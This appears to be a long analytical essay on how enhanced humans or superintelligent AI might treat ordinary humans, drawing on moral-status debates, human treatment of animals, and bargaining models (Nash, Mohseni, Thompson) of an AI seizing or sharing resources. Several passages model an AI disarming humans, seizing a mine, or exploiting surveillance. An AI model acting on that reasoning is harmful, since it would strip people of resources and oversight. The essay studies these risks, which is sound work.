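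These replies may show that creating post-persons is permissible, but they would not reassure the farmer. She would still lose the dose, and the person who took it would now have whatever immunity she lost. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, calls this the "inequality of immunity problem". He grants that people might fear it out of self-interest, but says it need not rationally worry anyone who accepts the usual reasons for ranking persons above animals.

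### Equal status with unequal stakes

DeGrazia prefers to solve the problem by dropping the idea of levels of moral status. On what he calls the interests model, every being that can feel has the same moral status, and differences in treatment depend on what each has to gain or lose. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four of them, the people may throw the dog overboard because it would lose less by dying than they would, without assuming that its interests matter less than theirs.

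This prevents the engineer from claiming a higher status, but he may not need one to get the dose. It would give him another 160 years of life and the farmer another 40, so a hospital that owned the dose and wanted to do the most good would give it to him. Suppose enhanced bodies need larger doses, so that the medicine for one engineer could save several farmers. Saving three farmers would add 120 years of life, so the hospital would still choose the engineer. Saving four would add as many years as saving him, and saving five would add more. If a year of his life also contained twice as much of whatever makes life good, it would take eight farmers to equal him. The hospital would then let seven farmers die to save him, even though it counted their interests as much as his.

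Douglas has made this objection to DeGrazia in general terms. Enhanced beings could have more interests than ordinary humans, or stronger ones, and morality might then favour them just as much as if they had higher status. He also warns against choosing a theory of moral status on the grounds that it reassures humans, since human wishes are not evidence about morality.

Health services in several countries already reason as the hospital does, comparing treatments by the years of healthy life they are likely to add. But many people believe in helping the worse off first. On that principle, the dose should go to the farmer, who will have the shorter life if both patients survive and would have lived only half of it if she died now. Whether the enhanced treated ordinary humans well would depend on how they balanced these two principles. The Yale law students in Fisman's study leaned towards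 the larger total.

Gray thinks radically enhanced beings would have lower moral status than ordinary humans. He argues that status should depend on vulnerability, and that enhanced people would probably gain direct control over their mental states. They might use implants to calm their fears or dull their pain, which would make them less vulnerable than anyone is now. On this view, the farmer has the stronger claim to the dose.

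That would be good news for ordinary humans, but it confuses being distressed by death with being harmed by it. The engineer may be calmer about dying than the farmer, but he would still lose his life. People don't normally think that a patient's life matters less because she bears pain well. Gray's idea works better for brain emulations. If the hardware running an emulation burned and someone restarted a copy saved the day before, the emulation would arguably lose only a day's memories, so its interest in being rescued from the fire would be weaker than a farmer's.

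An AI that couldn't feel anything would have no claim under the interests model, however intelligent it was, but it might have a very strong claim if status depended only on reasoning. An AI that could feel might outweigh the farmers if it had enough copies, as the emulations did in the reservoir example.

### Rights for the competent

Enhanced people could also try to protect ordinary humans by taking away their rights. Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence* quotes at length from a chapter by the philosopher Daniel Wikler, who thinks this might be justified. He starts by noting that societies already restrict the rights of adults who can't manage their own affairs. For example, a court may appoint a guardian to handle such a person's money or make medical decisions for them.

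Wikler points out that competence depends partly on surroundings. People with mild intellectual disabilities may do well on some farms but struggle in a city, because the more able majority has arranged city life to suit itself. Humane governments leave these people as much freedom as they safely can. But Wikler says nobody supposes they have a right to self-determination strong enough to rule out every arrangement that disadvantages them. If most people became enhanced and rearranged society to suit themselves, ordinary adults might be the ones who couldn't cope. Wikler says the enhanced would then be within their rights to take away everyone else's rights, presumably with humanitarian intent.

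The obvious reply is that an adult is competent if she can manage the tasks of ordinary life, such as understanding a lease, keeping to a budget and weighing up a doctor's advice. She doesn't become incompetent because her neighbour can do these things a thousand times faster. A liberal can therefore accept guardians for people who can't manage such tasks without accepting one for the farmer, who can manage them but is less able than enhanced people.

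This reply holds as long as the tasks stay the same, but the enhanced could change them. The farmer now signs one contract a year for her water, and she understands it. Suppose the enhanced replace the contract with a market in which the price for each field changes every second. The market wastes less water and suits people whose implants can follow it, but the farmer buys at the wrong moments and loses two harvests. A judge might then correctly find that she can no longer manage her own water supply, although she is as capable as before.

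Wikler has an enhanced majority in mind, but the enhanced minority in the imaginary country could redesign the water market too, since it drafts most of the laws. The new design could harm farmers even if its designers were only trying to save water.

The enhanced could avoid this by keeping a simple annual contract for anyone who wanted one. Ordinary humans already make similar accommodations for each other. Many countries require wheelchair ramps in public buildings, which suggests that people accept some duty to keep the world manageable for those who would otherwise be shut out. But they accept only a limited burden, and enhanced people might find it a much greater burden to slow their markets, courts and parliaments to a speed ordinary humans could follow. Some people already resent smaller concessions. A commenter on Overcoming Bias complained that warning labels and lessons paced for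 the least able pupils hold everyone else back.

The farmer could also let an AI adviser buy water for her. She would keep her legal rights and would probably do better than under a guardian she hadn't chosen. But like the water official, she might not be able to tell whose interests the adviser was serving.

Despite his doubts about post-persons, Buchanan also worries that enhanced people might form an economy and a political system in which ordinary humans couldn't usefully take part. As Gray describes it, Buchanan compares this to people who want to play bridge, who may reasonably leave out those who can play only the children's game Go Fish. Enhanced people could do this while accepting that everyone had equal moral status, and they might claim more rights for themselves because they had more use for them.

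Ordinary humans who couldn't take part in the enhanced beings' economy might be able to run their own, much as people who can't play bridge can move to another table, if the enhanced left them enough land and water. But if a country had one reservoir and a new water market controlled it, farmers couldn't withdraw from that market without losing their only water.

### Harm from familiar principles

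Moral beings with greater powers might treat ordinary humans better than humans now treat each other. Buchanan suggests that if post-persons were as morally advanced as DeGrazia imagines, they might solve many human problems. They would understand how much ordinary humans wanted to run their own lives and wouldn't exploit them. For ordinary humans, accepting a lower place in exchange might be a good bargain. His main condition is that enhanced beings must not become powerful before they become this moral.

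But even conscientious enhanced beings could do great harm without giving up human values. The hospital that saves one engineer instead of three farmers is doing as much good as it can with the medicine it has. If post-persons used farmers in lethal experiments, they would be applying a principle that most people accept when the subjects are monkeys. The judge who appoints a guardian for the farmer is protecting someone who keeps losing her harvests. Many humans now hold some version of each of these principles, mostly without expecting to be harmed by them.

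Enhanced beings who shared human values could still endanger ordinary humans, because some of the values people hold now would be dangerous to them if they were no longer the most capable beings. Ordinary humans would be safer if the enhanced believed that all persons have equal rights regardless of ability, and that the strong must keep the world manageable for the weak. The first belief would protect the farmer's dose, and the second her water contract.

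People who hold these beliefs now could try to pass them on to the first enhanced generation. They would have to explain why persons deserve this protection and animals don't, in a way that would convince someone who sees little difference between an ordinary human and a pig.

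## What the human treatment of animals shows

People who expect enhanced beings to treat ordinary humans badly often point to how humans treat pigs. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent beings would be to humans as humans are to animals.
2. Humans mostly disregard the interests of animals.
3. So superintelligent beings would mostly disregard the interests of humans.

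The conclusion also requires the assumption that humans disregard animals because humans are so much more powerful. The cause might instead be something peculiar to humans. People eat chickens because they like the taste, and a mind that does not eat would have no such motive. It might also lack the fondness that makes people keep dogs.

### Cyborgs and gorillas

The historian Yuval Noah Harari did much to popularise the comparison. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he suggests that anyone who wonders how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people should look at how people treat their less intelligent "animal cousins". He admits that the analogy is imperfect, but calls it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine". His cyborgs are upgraded humans, so he doesn't mean the argument to apply only to AI.

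The blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017) summarises Harari's view that people once attributed feelings to animals, trees and even rivers. In this account, farming and the religions that arose with it then lowered the standing of animals, as well as of slaves, serfs and commoners. If he is right, people came to think less of animals when they began to live off them more systematically.

He also makes the argument without using animals. In Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), the transcript of a talk, he says that even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built schools and hospitals for ordinary people, because they needed workers and soldiers. Modern armies already rely on fewer soldiers and more drones. If the economy changes in the same way, he fears that an upgraded elite will live alongside a "useless class" that has no economic or military value and therefore no political power. He expects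 the Swedes to be fine because their state has a tradition of welfare, but he worries about textile workers in Bangladesh. His account therefore allows that the values of the powerful can protect people who are no longer needed. He describes all this as possibilities, not a forecast.

A hostile review, Spiked's *Homo Deus* (2016), complains that Harari never explains why superhumans would want to make ordinary people obsolete. The reviewer thinks Harari, a vegan, assumes that humanity's successors will be as cruel as he believes humans are. Harari's diet has no bearing on whether he is right, but the complaint about the missing explanation is fair.

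Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the more modest claim that the fate of humans would depend on a superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the "gorilla problem". A review from the Cato Institute explains that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future except the one humans allow them. Russell asks whether humans could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among far more intelligent machines.

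This version doesn't require humans to treat gorillas badly, because even a gorilla in a well-run national park has lost control of its future. The argument about disregard requires more than a loss of control, so it depends on how animals have fared.

### Great apes

Mountain gorillas have done better than any other great ape. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that their population has grown from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000 now, thanks to decades of work by rangers, vets, governments and local people. Citizen Digital's *Rwanda* puts the number close to 1,100 and says no other great ape population is still increasing.

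People are fond of these gorillas and pay just to look at them, which has made the gorillas valuable. allAfrica's *Rwanda's Tourism Revenues Hit Rwf1tn in 2025* reports that gorilla tourism earned Rwanda $248 million that year. That is about $225,000 for each mountain gorilla in the world, including those in neighbouring countries.

Grauer's gorillas belong to the same species and live in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Their numbers have fallen by about 60% in roughly 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. Mines and farms have been taking over their forest, and fighting makes it hard to protect them. Few of the miners and farmers probably have anything against the gorillas, which happen to live on land that people want. Neither their usefulness to people nor people's affection for them has saved most of these gorillas, though their numbers have stayed fairly stable in a few places, including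 some that local communities manage.

The law protects great apes, but the *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018* found that poaching was still the most serious threat to most of them, and that every species was endangered or critically endangered. An ape can't report a crime or sue a government, so its legal rights protect it only as far as humans enforce them.

### Farmed animals

Humans slaughtered 83 billion land animals for meat in 2022, after 60 years of continuous growth, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* puts the 2023 total at over 85.4 billion and says it is growing more than twice as fast as the human population. Fish farms kill perhaps another 77 billion fish a year, and Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* says the number could be almost twice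 that.

Green Queen, a food news site, cites an estimate that 74% of farmed land animals, or about 23 billion at any given time, live on factory farms. Many of them never go outdoors.

There are so many farmed animals, and most of them live so badly, because they are useful to humans. Their usefulness gives them no leverage, because a chicken can't withhold its meat. A farmer who wants good work from a labourer has to keep her willing to do it, but he can eat a chicken without its cooperation. Ordinary humans would be in the chicken's position if enhanced beings wanted their land or their bodies and had no use for their work.

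### Pets

People treat pets well because they are fond of them. The pet industry estimates that Americans spend about $150 billion a year on their pets, most of which provide only company in return. Keeping pets is therefore one of the better ways humans treat animals, although Musk has warned that people who don't merge with AI might end up like pets.

Pet owners still make all the important decisions in the relationship, including where a dog lives, whether it may breed and when a vet should put it down. Breeders have given English bulldogs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. American shelters killed about 600,000 cats and dogs in 2024, mostly because nobody had adopted them.

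Pets are also a problem for the idea that the gap in power or intelligence determines how the weaker side fares. Pigs are by most accounts about as clever as dogs, and humans have much the same power over both. Yet a family that eats pork may pay thousands of dollars for its dog's surgery. People treat the two animals differently because they want different things from them. Human affection for dogs probably draws on the instincts that make people care for children, and enhanced humans might keep those instincts. An AI system would have something similar only if its training had produced it.

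### Working horses

Usefulness can also end quickly. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, attributes the collapse to tractors and motor vehicles. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before, but a tractor didn't need feeding through the winter. Owners bred fewer foals and sent many of the older animals to slaughter.

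The horse population has since recovered to between six and seven million, because people are fond of horses and enjoy riding them and watching them race. That is roughly a quarter of the number once kept for farm work.

The number of horses fell so fast because humans controlled their breeding. Ordinary humans would have an advantage over horses, because they don't need an employer's permission to have children. They would not disappear just because the enhanced stopped hiring them, provided they still had land and water. People can own land, which horses never could, but they could also lose it.

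### Honeyguides

The greater honeyguide, a small African bird, comes closest to trading with people. It eats beeswax but has trouble getting into a bees' nest, so it leads people to one. They smoke out the bees, break open the nest and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave behind.

Honey hunters in northern Mozambique summon honeyguides with a trill followed by a grunt. In experiments published in 2016, the biologist Claire Spottiswoode and two colleagues found that a honeyguide led the hunters about two-thirds of the time when they used this call, compared with about a third when they used other sounds. The hunters and the birds evidently both know the signal, and nobody has tamed or bred the birds.

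Even so, people decide how much the bird gets. Some Hadza hunters in Tanzania burn or bury the leftover wax so that the bird stays hungry and keeps guiding. Where people have started buying sugar or keeping bees in hives, they have often stopped following honeyguides.

This relationship also depended on usefulness, but the birds lost much less than the horses did when it ended. A honeyguide belongs to nobody and can live on other food, though it would rather have the wax.

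### Partners in biology

Biologists call a relationship between species a mutualism if both benefit. According to Mohseni, partners avoid exploitation mainly by choosing whom to deal with and by punishing cheats, and both methods depend on being able to withhold something the other needs. Soybean roots, for example, house bacteria that supply the plant with nitrogen. If the bacteria stop supplying nitrogen, the plant appears to cut their oxygen supply, and they reproduce less.

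Mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other. The most lasting mutualisms between very unequal partners tend to be those in which the stronger partner has taken control. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that began living inside larger cells well over a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the host's nucleus. Mitochondria are now in almost every animal and plant cell, but they can't live anywhere else.

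A few hosts do without mitochondria. *Monocercomonoides* is a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, where there is too little oxygen for mitochondria to be much use as a source of energy. Its ancestors still needed them to help make certain compounds containing iron and sulphur. Then those ancestors acquired bacterial genes that did the same job, and they eventually lost their mitochondria completely, ending a partnership that began before the first animals existed.

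A cell can't be fond of its mitochondria or feel that it owes them anything, so these cases resemble an AI system that doesn't care about humans more than they resemble an enhanced person whose mother is an ordinary human. Mohseni, who has a formal model of dependence between humans and AI, points out that domesticated animals survive on their owners' terms. Humans who survived that way would be the domesticated species, which is not what people hope for when they talk about a partnership with AI.

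### Why people don't trade with ants

The first premise is that superintelligent beings would be to humans as humans are to animals. When someone suggests that a superintelligent AI might trade with humans, a common answer is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that people who give this answer misunderstand why humans don't trade with ants.

Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, according to Grace. They could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, check walls for leaks, carry glue into cracks and sniff out explosives. Farmers have used them against other insects since about AD 400. Ants could also leave kitchens voluntarily, which would save people the cost of killing them. People can't take these services by force, because an ant colony has only some dirt and a few crumbs to steal.

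The price looks reasonable too. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. Grace allows $5 so that the colony would do better than by foraging. She estimates that meat ants stripping a small carcass move about 70 grams a day, while the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than 50 grams. A colony could therefore sweep the cafeteria for $5 a day, whereas light cleaning by a human costs about $35 an hour.

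Grace concludes that the trade fails because people can't communicate with ants, so nobody can tell them what the job is or that they would get sugar for doing it. AI systems can talk to humans, so this obstacle would not exist. The AI might have thoughts that no human could follow, but she thinks a useful deal requires very little shared understanding. For example, people could save many ants if they could tell them, "Go over there and we won't kill you."

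She admits that the comparison is less favourable to humans in another respect, because ants can do things that humans can't, while AI systems will probably eventually be able to do everything humans do. She expects humans to remain useful in some niches for a while.

One commenter replied that people can communicate with many animals, some of which understand payment, and still don't trade with them. A dog that stars in films may earn its trainer millions, but its own reward is a biscuit. If it won't perform, breeders can produce a more obedient one. Others objected that owners make small bargains with their pets, such as a treat for not barking at the doorbell. That is true, but the owner decides what to offer, whether to give it and whether the dog may leave.

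Another reply was that ants lack more than language. Even with a perfect translator, they probably couldn't plan the cleaning of a building or remember what they had agreed to. Grace partly accepts this, noting that an ant might not have enough memory to keep a promise it made five minutes earlier. Humans can keep promises, so this reply does little to support the claim that humans would be like ants to an AI.

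The objection about cost is harder for Grace to answer. An AI that could talk to humans might still prefer to build a machine that did the same work for less than it cost to feed a person. Tractors replaced horses even though riders can communicate with horses quite well.

Even the offer to get out of the way may be worth less than it seems. One commenter imagined people who settle in a country without permission, then offer to leave for $1,000, pointing out that removing them would cost $20,000. The government would probably see this as extortion and refuse. The commenter's own example of ants on an empty building plot suggests that farmers who had owned their land for generations would have a better moral claim than these settlers. But that claim would matter only to a being that cared who had been there first.

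### What humans can do that animals can't

Speech lets people do much more than trade, and it gives them options that horses did not have when tractors arrived. A farmer can promise the enhanced that she will maintain a sluice next year in return for water now. If they break the deal, she can produce the written agreement, and her grandchildren can still produce it after her death. She can also agree with every other farmer in the valley to stop work on the same day.

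*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives an example of how organised people might use this advantage. If a stronger being kept taking what they produced, they could threaten to produce only enough to survive, so that robbing them would no longer be worthwhile. The threat works only if the stronger being wants what they produce, so it would not have helped the gorillas, because humans wanted their land.

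A commenter on Grace's essay suggested slavery as a better comparison than livestock, since enslaved people could talk to their owners. They could also make promises and plans, yet slavery lasted for thousands of years. Those abilities eventually helped to end it in some places, in ways that were never open to farm animals. Enslaved people in Haiti organised a revolution and won, and others who had escaped wrote books that turned readers against slavery.

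But slave owners were no cleverer than the people they enslaved, and they couldn't listen to every conversation. Harari warned in his talk that algorithms that monitor all communication make a hostile population much easier to control, because people can't organise if they can't talk in private. An AI system or an enhanced elite might have far better surveillance than any government has now.

The most important difference is that humans can influence the stronger beings before they exist. As Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts it, humans "get to make the first move". Gorillas' ancestors could not influence what humans would want, but people can decide how to train an AI system or which genetic changes to allow.

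The first premise is also less convincing for the first few generations of enhanced people than for AI systems, because those generations would have family ties to ordinary humans, which humans have never had to pigs. The premise might become more convincing as those ties faded.

### If ants had designed humans

Moving first helps the weaker side only if it knows what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them. He assumes the method works, so humans do follow the ants' wishes as the ants understand them. He then writes seven short "memoirs" by the humans to explore whether the ants would be happy with the result.

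In the first, people do only what ants can understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, because ants don't know what it is. When an infection breaks out, the people keep building bridges and the colonies collapse.

The people in the second memoir have more freedom and a strong desire to kill anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them next to ant colonies and then enjoy spearing them. The anteaters eat some ants in the process. The ants could not have foreseen this when they chose what people should want, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards.

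The next three memoirs avoid such surprises by restricting people more. In the first, people may study disease but go on doing the same jobs for the ants as before. In the second, they may give ants information but not intervene, which doesn't help because ants can't understand infection. In the third, they may do only things that ants would recognise, so they can turn a sick ant away from the nest but can't develop a medicine against the fungus that is killing it. In all three, many colonies that people could have saved die.

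The sixth group may do anything except alter what is sacred to the ants, such as the ant hill. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety, but the ants stay on Earth because a hill on Mars would have to be a different kind of hill.

The last group tries to work out what the ants would want if they knew everything people know. A council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster, though its members disagree. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature. Lewis's theory of value had the same problem with the pianist.

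Conitzer finds none of these outcomes completely satisfactory. But the sixth is extremely good compared with how humans treat animals. The ants are safe and live as they always have, which Grauer's gorillas cannot expect. People might reasonably accept a similar outcome, even if it meant missing opportunities they could never have understood.

His thought experiment also depends on an intelligence gap so wide that a superintelligent being couldn't explain its plans to humans. If humans could follow those plans with enough time and help, they could object to the anteater farms before anyone built them. Conitzer isn't confident that the gap would be small enough for that, and he points out that even quantum physics seems to be near the limit of what people can grasp.

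He leaves out people who merge with AI or change their own biology. They might do better than his council because, like former ants, they would know from experience why an ant hill matters to ants. That is a reason to prefer enhanced humans to AI systems as the stronger party, but only if the enhanced humans still cared about what matters to ordinary humans.

### The golden rule applied downwards

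Harari also uses the comparison to criticise how people treat animals now. In *Homo Deus* he asks whether it would be acceptable for an AI to exploit or even kill humans to satisfy its own needs and desires and, if not, why people may do the same to pigs. *Talk to the Animals* quotes his suggestion that people have become interested in the fate of lower life forms "perhaps because we are about to become one".

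This amounts to a version of the golden rule, that people should treat those below them as they would want those above to treat them. It is a good argument against anyone who thinks being more intelligent than an animal is enough to justify eating it. It is weaker against someone who believes, as Buchanan does, that all persons are above a threshold and pigs are below it. Such a person can consistently eat pigs and object to being farmed by an AI, but would still have to explain why being below the threshold makes an animal's suffering matter so little.

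The golden rule gives a stronger being hardly any reason to follow it. Among equals, people who ignore the rule can expect others to treat them badly in return. An AI with nothing to fear from humans would lose nothing by ignoring it, and if it didn't care about humans, it would have no reason to care that they had been kind to pigs. If it already accepted the rule on moral grounds, it would protect humans whether or not they had followed it.

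There might be an exception if the stronger being expected to meet something stronger still. An enhanced generation might worry about how its more powerful successors would treat it, and so want to establish a custom of sparing the weak. But the custom would protect that generation only if its successors knew about it and cared about it. Beings who expected no more powerful successors would have no such worry.

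Stronger beings might learn from how humans treat animals. Enhanced children would grow up watching how adults treat them, and AI systems train on text in which people both defend and condemn factory farming. Nobody has shown that treating pigs better would make either group kinder to humans, but this is more plausible than a superintelligence rewarding humans for good conduct. While developers can still change an AI system, they could also watch how it treats weaker ones. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) similarly proposes judging superintelligence partly by how ethically it behaves towards much weaker beings.

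Humans themselves have not responded very strongly to the golden rule in their treatment of animals. Most of the more intelligent people in the British study of vegetarianism still ate meat. They had presumably heard the case against it, but the animals could not press that case themselves.

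## What gives a weaker party bargaining power

A weaker party can bargain only if it can refuse a deal and its refusal matters to the other side. Farmed animals can't refuse, but ordinary humans could, at least for a while. The terms they got would depend mostly on what would happen to each side if they refused, which economists call the disagreement point.

### Dividing a reservoir

Suppose the farmers and the enhanced minority in the imaginary country share a reservoir that supplies 100 units of water a year when they run it together. Before the enhanced existed, the farmers drew 30 units. If talks break down now, the farmers will still get 30 units through their old canals, and the enhanced will get 40 through their pumps. The other 30 will be wasted because both sides are needed to operate the main sluice.

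In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for what two rational bargainers would agree on. Each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get without one, and the bargainers choose the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If the farmers get x units, the product is:

(x − 30) × (100 − x − 40)

The product of the two gains is largest when x is 45, where each side gains 15 units and the product is 225. If the farmers got only 40, the gains would be 10 and 20, and the product would be 200. So the farmers get 45 units and the enhanced get 55. When each extra unit is worth as much as the last, under Nash's rule each side gets its disagreement point plus an equal share of the rest.

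Now suppose the enhanced dig a channel that lets them take most of the water on their own. If talks failed, they would get 80 units and the farmers 5. The two sides would split the remaining 15 equally, leaving the farmers with 12.5 units and the enhanced with 87.5. This deal is peaceful, and both sides prefer it to no deal. But the farmers get less than half of the 30 units they had before the enhanced existed, and Nash's rule does not protect that pre-contact baseline.

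Better negotiators wouldn't save the farmers. Economists often add weights to Nash's rule to represent bargaining power in a narrower sense, such as patience or the ability to commit to an offer. These weights affect only how the two sides split the gains. If the enhanced could claim 90% of the gains, the farmers would get 6.5 units. Even if the farmers could claim all the gains, they would get only 20.

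Changing the disagreement points would help more. Suppose the farmers could wreck the new channel, so that the enhanced would get only 50 units without a deal. There would then be 45 units to split, and the farmers would get 27.5. The threat alone would more than double their share, as long as the enhanced believed the farmers could and would carry it out.

### Dependence and threats

Mohseni uses Nash's rule in a model of humans and AI. In the model, one unit of resources has to be divided, and humans get a share x of it. The AI's payoff is a weighted average:

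(1 − care) × the AI's own output + care × human welfare

If humans get enough resources to keep working, the AI's own output is its capability multiplied by its share of the resources. Otherwise, it produces only a fraction of that amount. This fraction, its independence, is 0 if the AI can do nothing without humans and 1 if it doesn't need them.

Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is how productive those resources are. Before AI, humans hold all the resources, so x and s are both 1 and welfare is about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, humans can reach the same welfare with a fifth of them, because 5 × 0.2 is also 1.

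An AI with no care for humans gives them resources only to keep them working. If its independence is 0.7, it would lose 30% of its output without them, so it would give them up to 30% of the resources. Humans need 20% to match their baseline, so some deals leave both sides better off than if they had never met. If its independence is 0.9, it would give at most 10%, which is less than humans need. Exchange alone can therefore give humans enough only while independence is below 0.8. That limit would be lower if humans needed more than 20% just to keep working.

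The AI's capability doesn't affect this limit, because an AI that is ten times as capable gains ten times as much from human help but also produces ten times as much without that help.

Below the limit, humans might still get a bad deal. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only 5% of the resources if that was all they needed to keep working and they would be even worse off without a deal. Their welfare would then be about 0.22, roughly a third of the baseline. This could happen even if the AI depended on them completely. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. When the AI didn't care about humans, a deal that was good for both sides existed in 62% of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

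Humans could also have leverage over an AI that didn't need them if they could damage its work. To keep their baseline against a fully independent AI that didn't care about them, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of its potential output. If they could destroy five units, that would be half of what an AI of capability 10 could produce, but only 5% of what an AI of capability 100 could produce. The threat would work against the first AI but not the second, unless humans found ways to do more damage.

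The two kinds of leverage add up. An AI with independence of 0.9 would give humans 10% of the resources for their help and perhaps another 15% to avoid sabotage, which together are more than humans need. But an AI that shared resources only because of the threat would be better off without humans, so it would have a reason to look for a way to disarm them.

### How much care would be enough

Once the AI is fully independent and humans can't threaten it, they have to rely on its care. If it has all the bargaining power, it will keep giving them resources only while it values the improvement in their welfare more than the output it gives up. When humans have exactly the fifth they need, further resources raise their welfare at a rate of 5/e, or about 1.84. The AI will give them at least that much if:

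care × 1.84 ≥ (1 − care) × capability

This requires care of about 0.84 at capability 10 and about 0.98 at capability 100. The table applies the same reasoning to other levels of care, assuming that humans would be left with nothing without a deal.

| The AI's care | Human share at capability 10 | Human share at capability 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 0% |
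| 0.98 | 64% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 78% | 32% |

An AI with care of 0.9 is generous at capability 10 and gives nothing at capability 100. It cares about humans equally at both levels, but at capability 100 each unit of resources it gives them means giving up ten times as much output. More bargaining power for humans would make little difference. Mohseni shows that, under any division of the gains, the AI would need care of at least 0.76 at capability 10 and 0.97 at capability 100.

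These numbers depend on the units chosen for output and welfare, so a figure such as 0.98 doesn't describe how kind a real AI would have to be. Measuring the same AI's output in units half the size would change its capability from 10 to 20 and the required care from 0.84 to 0.92. Whatever the units, the required care still approaches 1 as capability grows.

That trend requires the AI's goals to be insatiable, meaning that the value it gets from extra resources keeps growing relative to the value humans get from them. Making as many paperclips as possible would probably qualify. An AI that wanted to prove a fixed list of theorems would have a satiable goal, since at some point more computers wouldn't help it. Mohseni compared the two assumptions in cases where the AI had high independence and bargaining power and humans had a lot to lose from conflict. The median care required was 0.98 if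 the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it didn't.

Humans might also come to need fewer resources to be satisfied. If their productivity grew in step with the AI's capability, the required care would level off. It would stay near 0.73 if productivity always equaled capability, or at 0.84 if productivity were always half of capability, as when they are 5 and 10. Mohseni doubts that productivity could keep pace indefinitely, because people need some land, food and energy however good their technology is.

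The AI also has to care about the right thing. Suppose developers train an AI to care about how satisfied people say they are, and only half of this measure tracks their actual welfare. According to Mohseni's formula, care of 0.9 for the measure is equivalent to care of about 0.82 for the people themselves, which would no longer be enough at capability 10.

### When robbery doesn't pay

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic, although he also assumes that the AI doesn't care about humans at all. In his example, a superintelligence wants zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the humans who own it or steal it. Thompson then makes the humans' position worse in three steps.

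At first, governments can still punish the AI. Suppose the AI's theft of some zinc would cost humans 10, and recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost them 6. Humans would punish the theft, so the AI, expecting this, would buy the zinc. If recovery and punishment cost 15, humans would put up with the theft, so the AI would steal.

In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals. People it robs can move to a rival's territory and produce zinc there instead. An AI that cares enough about its future income will take only some of the zinc, so that people stay.

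In the third case, people have nowhere to go. The AI can take everything now, but they will then have little reason to produce much zinc in future. Or it can act like a ruler who collects taxes, taking less each year and leaving people enough to make work worthwhile. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets each year from taxes. Let d be its discount factor, the value it places now on a unit it will receive next year. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − d), and stealing is worth S + ds/(1 − d). Taxing is at least as good if:

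T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives:

d ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose the AI could steal 100 units now and 10 a year afterwards, or collect 40 a year in taxes starting now. It would choose taxes if its yearly discount factor, d, were at least 2/3. With d at 0.9, taxes are worth 400 units and stealing is worth 190. With d at 0.5, taxes are worth 80 and stealing is worth 110, so it would steal.

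Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. That seems reasonable for an AI that is secure, but one that expected its developers to replace it next month would have much less reason to wait. A patient AI might limit its own power to tax, because people who trust the limit will invest more in their mines.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans respond by producing just enough to live on, the threat mentioned in *What the human treatment of animals shows*. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, so it may pay in advance. Suppose buying the zinc would be worth 50 to the AI once delivered, and ignoring humans and spending its effort elsewhere would be worth 30. It would pay if it valued a benefit on delivery at least 60% as much as the same benefit now. Otherwise it would ignore the humans, who would be left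 with a bare living. If they took the payment and then produced nothing, the AI would seize what little they had, so they would do better to keep their promise. In this case the model excludes forced labor, though a being this strong could presumably impose it.

Thompson and Mohseni also have different standards of success. Thompson asks whether humans would avoid losing everything, and he accepts that their welfare falls as their position weakens. He says his argument about taxes also applies to slavery, since a patient owner would feed, treat and educate slaves if this made them produce more. Mohseni asks whether humans would be at least as well off as before AI. If humans paid heavy taxes forever, the outcome could meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's.

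### When the AI can run the mine

In the first of Thompson's four cases, a government that can cut off an AI's electricity has leverage even if its citizens make nothing the AI wants. The other three depend on human production, because the AI holds back to get what people will produce later. A rival has no economic reason to take in refugees if it has no use for their work, and nobody pays in advance for something they can make more cheaply themselves.

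Suppose the AI learns to run the zinc mine with robots, so the mine yields 50 units a year after the AI drives the people out. In the condition for taxation, s is now 50 instead of 10, so the AI would tax people only if d were at least 60/50, or 1.2. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so the AI would always seize the mine. Being more patient now increases the advantage of seizing the mine over taxing the miners. With d at 0.9, taxing them is still worth 400, but seizing the mine is worth 550.

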